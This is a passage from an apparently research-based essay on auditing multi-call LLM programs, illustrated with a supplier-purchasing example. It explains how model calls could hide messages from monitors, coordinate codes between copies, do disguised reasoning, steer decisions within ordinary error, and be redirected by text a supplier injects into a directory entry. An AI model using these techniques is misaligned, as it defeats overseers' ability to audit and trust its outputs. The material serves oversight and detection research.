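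Rhymes and articles give little evidence about the kind of planning a business might care about, which involves many actions that depend on one another. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested such planning directly in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They compared language models with classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal.

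The tasks came from eight domains of an international planning competition, including stacking blocks, running an elevator, pushing boxes around a warehouse and delivering packages by truck. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in total, so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. A separate program checked every plan step by step, and any valid plan counted, however long. The classical planners had 30 minutes for each task.

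In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which ignores what the names mean, but it removes many of the hints a language model could use.

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
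| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 performed about as well as LAMA, a standard baseline, when the names in the tasks were meaningful. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the current version of the study, solved more tasks than either of the 2023 competition winners, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, and solved only 14 fewer when the names were replaced with random ones. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

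Memory may have helped the models even when the names were random. In four of the domains, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure. In the other four it never did, yet it solved 134 tasks there with random names, compared with 141 with normal ones. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success.

The models wrote out long reasoning before they gave these plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-4.1, an earlier model that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, solved almost nothing. The comparison therefore shows what a single call can do when the model can write out its reasoning, but it isn't evidence of what happens within a forward pass.

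Whether an auditor can read the reasoning behind a call depends on what the wrapper program stores. The purchasing program stores none of it, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could work through 60,000 tokens about which suppliers would remain after the sort, and the record would show only seven names. If the program kept the text, an auditor could learn a lot from it. Corrêa and colleagues could see from Gemini's reasoning that it often solved block-stacking tasks by first putting every block on the table. The reasoning also showed that Gemini had recognised the disguised puzzles, and they could not have learned this from the finished plans.

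### How opaque serial depth works

If an overseer stores all the written reasoning, unrecorded planning can only happen in the computation between one token and the next. The upper limit of 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B, mentioned earlier, is a limit on the length of that computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate such figures by treating the network as a *circuit*, a diagram of simple operations joined by wires. An operation may combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that can run side by side count only once.

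Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The last step in each hidden unit changes negative numbers to zero.

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 operation) and replaces a negative result with zero (1). All four units work at the same time, so the depth is 2.
2. In the second hidden layer, each unit receives four numbers. It multiplies each by a weight, all at once (1). It then adds the four products, which takes 2 operations in sequence, because addition combines two numbers at a time: it adds two pairs and then adds the two sums. Removing negative results takes 1 more, so the depth is 4.
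3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ sequential operations, so even very wide layers add little depth.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and some are shallower than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a huge table listing the answer to every possible input, because looking up an answer could take fewer steps than computing it. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the depth.

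For the *opaque* depth, they count only the longest path between readable points, which in an ordinary Transformer is one forward pass. The bounds for Gemma 3, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens, are:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
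| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The largest model has 62 layers. In 52 of them, each token can draw only on a recent stretch of text, and each of these layers has a depth of 185 operations. In the other 10, each token can draw on the whole text, and each layer has a depth of $165 + 2\log_2 T$, or 199 at the maximum $T$ of about 128,000 tokens. The layers' combined depth is $52 \times 185 + 10 \times 199 = 11{,}610$ operations. Turning tokens into numbers at the start and back into a token at the end adds another 52.

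These figures depend on which circuit is analysed. An automatic calculator that the researchers released gives 14,856 for the same model because it uses a less efficient circuit. The true depth could also be well below 11,662. The number of sequential operations does not show whether the network has learned to use them for planning.

### Why planning is hard for a shallow circuit

Computer scientists have a theoretical reason to think that a shallow circuit cannot plan well in general. A standard model of planning is the *Markov decision process*, in which an agent in some state $s$ chooses an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with a known probability. The value of being in a state at time $t$, assuming the best possible choices from then on, is

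$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

A firm planning its orders for a year would first find the best decision for December in each possible situation. It would use those results to find the best decisions for November, and so on back to January. Many computers could work on all the December situations at once, but none could finish November before December was done, so adding computers would not reduce the number of sequential steps.

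Particular problems have shortcuts, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis which implies that no shortcut works for all of them if some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true. In that case, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve the general problem.

The depth of a Transformer's forward pass grows slowly with the length of the text. For Gemma 3 27B, doubling the length adds only 20 operations to that depth. As planning problems grow, the chain of reasoning they need should eventually become too long for one pass, and the model will then have to write down intermediate results.

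"Eventually" here means as problems grow without limit. The theorem does not establish the size at which a particular model will fail. A sequence of 11,662 operations is more than long enough for small plans, including, as far as the theory goes, one about three suppliers.

### How far models plan in practice without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead models can look in a single forward pass. They used a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead outwards from a central point. The model receives a list of all the links and the end point of one path, and must name the first point on the way there. Since the paths look alike near the centre, the model has to trace the right one across its whole length to answer. The researchers trained each model on paths of a single length and gave it feedback only on whether its final answer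 was correct.

The researchers trained a tiny network from scratch, and it managed paths of 3 steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed 5 after extra training on the puzzle. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, but with its written reasoning switched off, it managed 5 steps without examples and 7 with some examples in the prompt. Their standard was generous, because a model passed at a given length if it did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of paths. When they taught models to write out the route, the models solved paths of 20 steps after very little training.

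The gap between 7 steps and 20 supports the view that models need to write things down to plan at length. It also shows how loose the theoretical bound is, although the two figures use different units and come from different models. A circuit operation is one addition or multiplication, and each puzzle step takes many of them.

The 7-step limit may not be firm. After training on 5-step paths, models could solve some 8-step paths, which no model had learned directly. In earlier work that Xu and colleagues discuss, even small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass when their training mixed short and long paths. The difficulty in the newer experiment was therefore discovering the method from final answers alone, and a Transformer that has found the method can apply it to longer paths. Ordinary training data mixes easy and hard problems, so it may help models find the method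 more than the experiment's data did. The study also does not cover later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A ceiling of 7 steps is also not very reassuring for a short program. If the first call omits supplier H, the second cannot score it, the code cannot keep it, and the third call cannot choose it. Looking ahead through these four events may be harder or easier than tracing a path through a puzzle, and the model would also have to judge how attractive each supplier was. But nothing in these results suggests that four steps are out of reach. A low ceiling is more reassuring about a scheme that would need dozens of calls.

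### What changes if the program keeps the reasoning

Suppose the supplier-listing call runs on Gemma 3 27B and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it returns its list. If the program stores those tokens and a person can read them, each token is a readable point. The longest unreadable chain is still one forward pass, so the bound stays at 11,662.

If the program discards the reasoning, an auditor who has only the record sees the prompt, then the list, and nothing in between. The definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves it to the user to decide which points count as readable. An auditor could reasonably count only what the record holds. The 2,000 forward passes then form a single chain, because each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, and the bound becomes

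$$2{,}000 \times 11{,}662 = 23{,}324{,}000,$$

or about 23 million operations, plus one more pass to begin the answer.

Sheffield and colleagues' version of the measure ignores whether anyone kept the text, so it would give 11,662 in both cases. That suits a question about the model, but for a question about the record it makes more sense to count only the text that was kept.

The figure of 23 million comes from applying a definition, and nobody has measured a model planning at that depth. It is also an upper bound because only the chosen token passes from one forward pass to the next. Gemma 3 chooses from 262,144 tokens, so each choice carries at most 18 bits of information, and this limit applies 2,000 times along the chain. Even so, models that reason this way solve planning tasks with hundreds of steps, so 18 bits per token is evidently enough for substantial planning.

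The purchasing program discards its reasoning, so the larger bound applies to it. If the model's provider returns the reasoning, storing it would take little disk space and reduce the bound by a factor of 2,000. The auditor could then search the 2,000 tokens for a mention of supplier H. If the text did not mention H, any plan to exclude it would have to fit into the short computations between tokens, unless some of the text meant more than it appeared to.

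## Hidden messages in the outputs of calls

Stored reasoning and the scores, names and sentences that calls pass to one another help an auditor only if they mean what they appear to mean. Several current models can use steganography, hiding a message in ordinary-looking output, when researchers instruct them to. In one recent experiment, pairs of models learned to do this because their score depended on it. Models can hide a short message much more easily than a chain of reasoning.

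### The classical definition

The standard definition comes from cryptography. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a statistical test. An observer sees a text and must decide whether it came from a source of ordinary texts or from a source of texts with hidden messages. If $P_C$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities with which these two sources produce each possible text $x$, the relative entropy

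$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

limits how well any observer can tell them apart. A scheme is $\epsilon$-secure if $D$ is below $\epsilon$. It is perfectly secure if the two distributions are identical, which makes $D$ zero.

Suppose the third call in the purchasing program normally uses one of two stock phrases in its justification, each half the time. If calls with hidden messages used the first phrase 90% of the time, $D$ would be about 0.74 bits, and an auditor who counted phrases in a few dozen records would notice the difference. If those calls also used each phrase half the time, counting phrases would not expose the messages.

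To run this test, the auditor has to know how often an innocent call uses each phrase. The classical setting, as described in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), assumes that the sender, the receiver and the adversary all know the distribution of ordinary texts. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) that this assumption is circular for a language model's reasoning, because someone would have to know which samples are innocent before collecting them. Samples from another model are a poor substitute, because normal reasoning differs a great deal between models and training methods.

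Odd wording doesn't reliably show whether an output contains a hidden message either. OpenAI's o3 has produced reasoning with strangely chosen words, and it is unclear whether they were a harmless product of training or an attempt to encode something. A well-hidden message may also look entirely normal.

### A definition based on usefulness

Anwar and colleagues start from the fact that a hidden message has a purpose, so it should help somebody do something. They compare a *receiver*, which may know how to read the text, with a *sentinel*, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't. The auditor sets both of them a task, once without the text $Z$ and once with it. If $U$ is the best average score an agent can reach, the text is worth

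$$I = U(\text{with } Z) - U(\text{without } Z)$$

to that agent, and the *steganographic gap* is

$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}.$$

A positive gap means the text contains something the receiver can use and the sentinel can't. Dividing the gap by $I_{\text{receiver}}$ gives the share of the text's usable information that the sentinel misses.

Suppose the firm doesn't want ownership to affect its final choice of supplier, so it removes the owners' names from the directory entries for the third call but leaves them in for the second. One of the three remaining suppliers belongs to a former director, and the auditor suspects that the scores reveal which one. Without the scores, the third call's model and a sentinel each guess correctly 33% of the time. With the scores, the model is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 36%. The scores therefore raise the model's accuracy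 by 57 percentage points and the sentinel's by 3. The gap is 54 points, which means the sentinel misses about 95% of the usable information.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a model they had trained to keep track of a coin in a private vocabulary. A sentinel without that training missed 92% of the usable information, while a sentinel identical to the receiver missed essentially none. In a related test, the sentinel missed less when it had more time to reason, because it more often worked out the vocabulary.

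The method requires a text that the auditor can replay to both agents, responses that are harmless during the test, and a hidden message whose effect shows up before the test ends. The purchasing program suits the method because the record stores every output and no call can place an order. But the auditor must also pick the right task. When Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some reasoning and left its numbers alone, the gap was near zero for solving the problem but large for detecting whether the text mentioned being evaluated. Similarly, an auditor of the purchasing program who asked only about ownership could miss a message about price.

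A gap of zero may also mean that the receiver is a poor reader. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told three models to hide messages in 7,200 texts and then recover them. In 168 cases, the model failed to recover a message that ordinary code could reconstruct from the text. The formal definition avoids this problem by assuming the best possible reader of a given kind, but an auditor can only test the readers available.

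### Omissions, lies and unclear text

If the first call leaves supplier H off its list, the list is incomplete, but the third call gets no more information about H from it than the auditor does. An omission becomes a message only if a later call can interpret what a missing name stands for.

Any reader can also see a lie. If the third call had written a delivery time of 14 days in the purchase plan when the directory listed 30, anyone could have found the error by checking the directory. A vague sentence such as "Reliable delivery at a fair price" may simply be of little use to anyone.

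A model might reason in text that looks like gibberish and still use it to get the right answer. Anwar and colleagues count this as steganography because the sentinel can't use the text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) calls it *encoded reasoning* and keeps it separate, because the model doesn't try to make the text look innocuous. This distinction is more practical for oversight, since an auditor can see that gibberish needs explaining and a program can reject it.

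Text can also convey information that its writer was supposed to leave out, in a way that a careful reader can detect. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its own summary. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. The researchers rewarded the model for gloomy summaries of the English applications and cheerful summaries of the Welsh ones, and penalised any mention of nationality. A model without this training predicted the decisions from the summaries with the same 88% accuracy. The summaries were biased, but there was no steganographic gap because any capable reader could use their tone to predict the decisions.

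### What a message between calls needs

For one call to pass a hidden message to another, four things have to be in place:

- *A sender with something to convey.* The second call sees who owns each supplier, and the third doesn't.
- *An interface with room.* The second call has to return scores, and several different sets of scores would look reasonable.
- *A later call that receives the output.* The code passes on only three of the scores. The third call's justification goes into the record, where no other call reads it, so a message there would need a reader outside the run.
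- *A shared way of reading it.* The third call must connect certain scores with a certain meaning.

A programmer can inspect the interface and the path of each output by reading the wrapper. The other two conditions depend on the model.

### How much room the purchasing program leaves

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An output with $N$ possible values can hold at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which gives these limits for a full list of eight suppliers:

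| Output | Possible values | Most it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Eight scores from 0 to 100 | $101^8$ | 53 bits |
| The three suppliers and scores that reach the third call | $56 \times 101^3$ | 26 bits |
| Eight scores on a five-level scale | $5^8$ | 19 bits |
| The choice of one supplier in eight | $8$ | 3 bits |

The 56 in the second row is the number of ways to pick three suppliers from eight. The sort and the cut therefore halve the room for hidden messages between the two calls, although the firm added them only to find the best suppliers.

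All these figures are upper bounds. To reach 53 bits, the call would have to treat every combination of scores as equally usable, including 0 for an excellent supplier and 100 for a hopeless one. A buyer would soon notice. A sender that wants its outputs to keep their ordinary distribution has less room. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that the most it can hide is the Shannon entropy of the ordinary outputs,

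$$H = -\sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2 P_C(x),$$

which measures how unpredictable those outputs are. If honest runs gave each supplier one of four neighbouring scores, equally often and independently, the entropy would be 2 bits per supplier and 16 bits for all eight. If honest runs always gave the same scores, there would be no room at all.

Reducing the number of possible scores from 101 to five leaves much less room for a hidden message, and the firm may lose little, since few buyers could explain the difference between an 83 and an 84. The free-text justification can carry far more hidden information than any of the scores. With Gemma 3's vocabulary, 20 tokens could hold up to 360 bits, though the usable amount would be much smaller because ordinary English is predictable. The firm could have the model choose from a short list of reasons instead of writing its own.

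The interface can only be narrowed so far, because the decision itself takes up bits. A call that picks one of eight suppliers must be able to return eight different answers, which takes 3 bits. If the firm allowed only one answer, nothing could leak, but the call would be useless. To send a message with these bits, the call may have to pick a worse supplier. When two suppliers are equally good, though, the choice between them can carry a message without making the decision worse.

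Security researchers have known about this problem since 1973, when Butler Lampson asked how a customer could stop a program from leaking the confidential data it worked on. In his example, the program sends its owner a bill whose exact amount could encode something about the customer. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies Lampson's problem to AI agents and argues that limiting the number of leaked bits doesn't limit the harm they can do. A faulty program might leak an arbitrary fragment of a customer's file, but a strategic agent with only one bit available would use it for the most damaging fact, such as whether the customer is about to default on a loan. If sender and receiver both recognise which fact matters most, they don't need to use any bits to specify which question the message answers.

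His note makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. The argument applies only if the calls act strategically and treat the same fact as important. He grants that counting bits works well when the harm is spread across a whole record, because a few bits then reveal little. In the purchasing program, three bits could not convey the supplier directory, but one bit could convey whether a particular supplier belongs to a former director.

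### When a message joins two calls

The second and third calls are nominally separate computations, with a list of scores passed between them. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of opaque serial depth, that list counts as a readable point only if a person can read everything in it that the third call uses.

Suppose the second call works out which supplier belongs to the former director and hides the answer in the scores. The third call reads the answer and weighs it against price and delivery time. The reasoning behind the order is then split between the two calls, and no one can see the step that connects them. If each call ran on Gemma 3 27B and discarded 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the bound would rise from about 23 million operations for one call to about 47 million for the pair.

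The connection can carry at most 26 bits, which is enough for a conclusion but not for the reasoning behind it. However, the third call may need only the conclusion, and it can then do any amount of unrecorded reasoning from there.

### Whether copies of a model share a code

The calls in a wrapper have no opportunity to agree on a code, but they may not need to if they run on the same model, because two copies have learned the same associations and may find the same signals obvious. Schroeder de Witt compares this to a *Schelling point*, a solution that people choose without communicating because each expects the other to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station.

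Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested the idea on seven models. One copy of a model received two words, with one marked as the target, and wrote a description of each. A second copy, with no access to the first, read the descriptions and had to name the target. A pair of words counted as a success only if the second copy named the target correctly both times, once with each word as the target. Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

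When the sender could write anything, five of the seven models succeeded on more than 90% of the pairs, often by stating which word was the target. The researchers then told the sender to avoid signals that an outsider would notice, and had another model flag the obvious ones. Success rates fell to between 5% and 64% for six of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 92% of the pairs.

So at least one model can coordinate with a copy of itself without an agreed code. But both copies had been told they were playing a game, and the receiver had been told there was a target to find, whereas nobody tells the third call in the purchasing program to look for anything. The flagging model was also small and checked only for blatant signals, and Shirnin and Kudelya concede that some of what it let through could count as explicit.

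The researchers also tested pairs of different models, which succeeded between 40% and 83% of the time, compared with 100% for copies of the same model. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of copies, because they used only 30 word pairs on which each model had already succeeded with itself, so the 100% was guaranteed. On the full set of 300 word pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had succeeded with its own copy only 39% of the time.

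Tailor and colleagues' results suggest that a model's success at recovering hidden messages depends on its skill at reading them as well as on how similar it is to the model that wrote them. They gave three models the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini-3.5-Flash, and told each model which rule the writer had followed. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. But on a separate set of 72 texts, more detailed instructions raised Claude's total from 5 to 57. An auditor therefore learns little when a model finds nothing in a text, and might do better with a copy of the model that wrote the text.

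Copies that start without a code can also develop one. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a security incident in which the sender knew which of four connections was malicious. The sender had to summarise a public report for the receiver and keep its finding confidential. A monitor checked every summary. The receiver then chose a connection to block, and both learned whether the choice was right. The pair scored when the receiver chose correctly, so the scoring rewarded the disclosure that the instructions prohibited.

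Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol began at chance, 25%. After 60 rounds, the receiver found the malicious connection 98.8% of the time, and the monitor had approved all of the final summaries. A receiver that got the same summaries without the history of earlier rounds scored 26.2%, so nearly all of the success in this task came from experience, and being a copy of the sender helped very little.

Results with other senders, again with Sol as receiver, varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 96.2%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three out of ten games, and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near chance. The monitor blocked most of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages.

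When Dineen and colleagues asked separate copies of Sol to match four weather descriptions with four values, senders and receivers already favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When a sender followed this order, a new receiver understood it from the first round. With descriptions of inspections, shared expectations gave no clear advantage over a simple strategy of elimination. Copies of a model seem to share the associations that most people would also find natural, and these are the easiest for an auditor to guess.

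The purchasing program gives each call a new prompt with no history, which is close to the condition in which Sol's receiver failed. Programmers could easily change that without seeing it as a risk. To improve the choices, they might show the calls earlier purchases and whether the buyer was satisfied, which would give the calls both a history and feedback. In the experiment, a receiver that had already learned the code needed only the latest eight rounds to reach 95.6%.

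*Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues) points out that rewriting each output before the next call sees it can disturb a message in the wording but not information carried by the choice itself. In the Sol games, rewriting the final summaries reduced the receiver's accuracy from 98.8% to 45%. Three new pairs that worked with rewritten summaries from the first round still reached 75% to 87.5%.

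### Reasoning inside a disguised text

*Steganographic reasoning* is harder than hiding a message that has already been worked out, because the model has to work through a problem step by step in a text that appears to be about something else, using that text as its notes. If models could do this, an auditor could read every word of the stored reasoning and still miss a plan.

The studies from 2025 found early signs of the simpler skill, hiding messages. In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could hide messages after being trained to, when prompted to, and in realistic situations where doing so would have been useful but nobody asked for it. They called the models' abilities rudimentary, though explicit guidance improved them markedly. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) showed that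 poorly specified training rewards can produce unintended hidden communication.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) used only prompts to test for hidden reasoning. Five models had to answer a question while solving an unrelated arithmetic or school mathematics problem and concealing the work in their answer. None of the 83 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 gave two correct answers to the hidden problems, but its concealed text contained no working steps, so it had probably solved them internally.

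Karpov also gave 28 models an easier task, in which they had to hide a simple number sequence in an ordinary answer. The sequences counted in regular steps, which requires very little reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. On the shortest sequences, which had four digits, it got 92% of the numbers correct, but the whole sequence was correct only 54% of the time. At 50 digits, it got 12% of the numbers correct. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 55% across three versions of Claude Opus.

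Schulz and colleagues tested newer models separately on hiding information and on using hidden notes to reason. In the reasoning test, each model had to answer an ordinary question while secretly tracking a changing value, such as the position of a ball under moving cups, in the text of its answer. In the hiding test, they gave the model the values and asked it only to hide them. Of the eight models they prompted, including GPT-5.5, several could hide given values accurately and inconspicuously, but none answered the hidden problem better with disguised notes than without notes. Typically the first few values were right and the rest were guesses, as if the model had worked out a few steps internally and then lost track.

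Training changed this only partly. With reinforcement learning, a mid-sized Qwen model learned to hide given values within about a hundred steps. After 760 steps of training in hidden reasoning, it got 69% of the values right on a task where guessing gives 50%. Schulz and colleagues also trained six models directly on correct examples. The four that learned hidden reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training for it as for hiding a message. The other two did not learn it in the training they received.

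The one exception was when the ordinary task was to try out many ways of packing a bag. GPT-5.5 then solved the hidden problem 92% of the time from a prompt alone, compared with 46% without notes. The mid-sized Qwen model learned to do this in about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers changed one value in the successful models' notes, the models usually carried the error forward or lost track, so they were apparently using the notes.

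The researchers hypothesize that hidden reasoning normally requires a model to read its last hidden value, compute the next one, hide it, and continue a sensible text, all in the same forward pass. They think the ordinary text took almost no effort in the packing task because it didn't matter which combinations the model tried. They warn that the records of AI agents are full of similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code.

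These results support keeping a model's written reasoning, because a long plan is hard to disguise in it. They are less reassuring about messages between calls. If the wrapper discards a call's reasoning, the model can reason in plain language and hide only its conclusion in the output, which is easier than disguising the reasoning itself.

### Ability and spontaneous use

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers asked for concealment, trained models to do it or set up a reward for it. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They suggest three possible reasons: current training gives models little reason to hide their reasoning, models have limited control over what they write in it, and steganography is hard to learn.

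Few developers have published tests for encoded reasoning, and when Anwar and colleagues wrote, Anthropic was the only leading developer to have reported any. Its researchers have another model reword a trained model's reasoning, then train separate copies of the original base model on the two wordings. If the copy trained on the original wording does better, that wording may have contained extra information. Karpov notes that an early test of this kind, by Fabien Roger on Claude 3.7, detected no encoded reasoning.

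If the test finds no difference, that is only weak evidence that the outputs contain no hidden message, because the rewording may have left a message intact or the base model may have failed to learn the code. The test can also give a false positive if the rewording drops a legitimate step of the argument.

Dineen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to spontaneous use, because nobody suggested a code and the instructions prohibited disclosure. But the models could reliably earn their reward only by disclosing the secret. The second call in the purchasing program has no such reward if it runs on an ordinary model with a new prompt each time. It would have one if the firm trained all three calls together on business results and information about the owner helped the third call pick profitable suppliers. The second call would then learn which scores led to good orders, and the third would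 learn how to read them, without any instruction to hide anything.

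## How outputs steer a wrapper whose program is fixed

A call can influence a purchase without a hidden message, because the program acts on whatever scores it receives. In the recorded run, the scoring call gave supplier B 88 points. If it had given B 78, the same code would have kept D, F and E, so the last call could not have picked B and the firm would have bought its chairs elsewhere.

The programmers fixed a set of possible results and a rule for choosing among them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *control-flow plan* for a program that exists before the run and determines which actions happen, and in what order, from the values returned during the run. Those values can select a branch of the plan but can't add a new one. The purchasing program will therefore never email the firm's accounts to a stranger, but the calls can make it order from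 any supplier in the directory that passes the budget and delivery checks.

### Steering, honest error and injected text

To say that a call changed the result, an auditor needs a baseline. The natural one is the action the wrapper would have taken had the call done its stated task well. Let $a(y)$ be the wrapper's final action when the call returns the output $y$, and let $y^*$ be the output of a call that does the task well. A permitted output changes the action if

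$$a(y) \neq a(y^*).$$

This is *steering* if the call's answers also favour a particular result, either because the model works towards it or because training gave the model that tendency.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a similar baseline to define security for agents that read text from strangers. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same safeguards, but whose model never obeys instructions in that text. A disclosure counts as a leak only if the reference agent would never have revealed the same thing. For example, suppose a user lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If a message tricks the assistant into sending the calendar, that isn't a leak, because the reference agent would also send it in response to a genuine request. Sending a password reset code would be a leak, because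 the reference agent would never send one.

The comparison is between results, not motives, so a call that favours B has not steered the purchase if B would have won anyway. Both sides of the comparison use the same wrapper, so a bad rule in the program, such as one that makes the shortlist too short, is the programmers' mistake and not steering.

Dongol's baseline is exact enough for a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify results about 25 small example agents. Those results cover leaks but not wrong actions that reveal nothing. Scoring suppliers well has no such exact definition. Two good buyers might rank the same firms differently, so the baseline is often a range of acceptable rankings. A call that always ranks B above an equally good rival stays within that range, even though the rival could reasonably object.

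Honest errors can also change the action. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw this in tests on managing industrial equipment. Sometimes a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The main program continued with the wrong data because a model had written the program before the helper replied and hadn't included a check for such substitutions.

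An accidental error depends on what makes the task difficult, not on which supplier it helps. If the listing call missed supplier H only because of how H's directory entry was worded, it would also have missed supplier B if B's entry had been worded the same way. A call that steers towards B would be more likely to find B however the directory described it.

In *prompt injection*, the influence comes from outsiders. A supplier could put text addressed to the model in its own directory entry and ask for a high score. If the model complied, the order might change as it would under steering, but the auditor would have better evidence, because the record includes the supplier's entry. A bias in the model itself leaves no such trace in the inputs. It is also harder to block, because the program exists to use the model's answers, whereas developers can keep outsiders' text away from the code that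 chooses actions.

### Where a call's answers have influence

An omission from the first list is final. The record contains both the directory and the list, so an auditor who went through the whole directory would find H. But a list of seven plausible names gives no sign that one is missing, and asking the model to explain its choices may not help. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a tool that recommends products from customer reviews. If the model cites reviews, readers can check that a product meets a criterion, but they may still not learn why the tool left out other products.

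The way a task is divided can also determine the result. Programmers divided the purchasing task, but in a résumé screener that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a model writes the ranking criteria and separate calls then score each résumé. Suppose a similar program compares a cheap supplier that scores 90 for price and 60 for speed with a fast one that scores 70 for price and 85 for speed. With equal weights, the fast supplier wins by 77.5 to 75. If price counts for 60%, the cheap one wins by 78 to 76. The scores are accurate in both cases. A buyer can see the weights in the record and dispute them, but neither choice looks anomalous.

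Some wrappers also let the model decide when to stop searching. If the purchasing program considered suppliers one at a time and ordered from the first that a call judged good enough, a "yes" for B would end the search before it reached D. The record would contain that answer and the number of suppliers considered, so an unusually short search might attract attention. But the record would not show what a longer search would have found.

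Free text influences any later call that reads it. For example, if the purchasing program's scoring call also wrote a comment on each supplier, the last call's output might depend on whether the comment was "some late deliveries" or "usually on time", even if both described the same history. Setting aside hidden messages, a person reading the comment can notice its slant, but ordinary code can't easily check for it.

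Scores give an auditor less evidence. A score stands out if it contradicts something else in the record, such as 95 points for a supplier that can't deliver in time, but not if it is only a few points too high.

### A reversal within ordinary error

In a simpler purchase, only A and B qualify, and the code orders from whichever scores higher. Their true scores, which a perfect assessment would give, are 90 for B and 84 for A. The scoring call's unintentional errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of its scores fall within 5 points of the true value.

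Suppose the call lowers B's score by 4 points and raises A's by 4. B gets 86, A gets 88, and the code orders from A. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, an honest score is off by 4 points or more 42% of the time, so neither score looks suspicious.

Looking at the two scores together helps only a little. If their errors are independent, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of

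$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}.$$

An honest call would shift the difference by 8 points or more in A's favour about 13% of the time. It would also reverse the ranking fairly often, because B's true lead is only 6 points. The table compares an honest call with two kinds of steering:

| What the scoring call does | How often A gets the order |
|---|---|
| Makes only honest errors | 20% |
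| Makes honest errors, but also gives A 4 extra points and B 4 fewer | 61% |
| Returns exactly 88 for A and 86 for B | 100% |

A single order to A is therefore weak evidence of the 4-point lean. A call with the lean is about three times as likely to produce that order as a call without it, so an auditor would need many purchases to tell the two apart.

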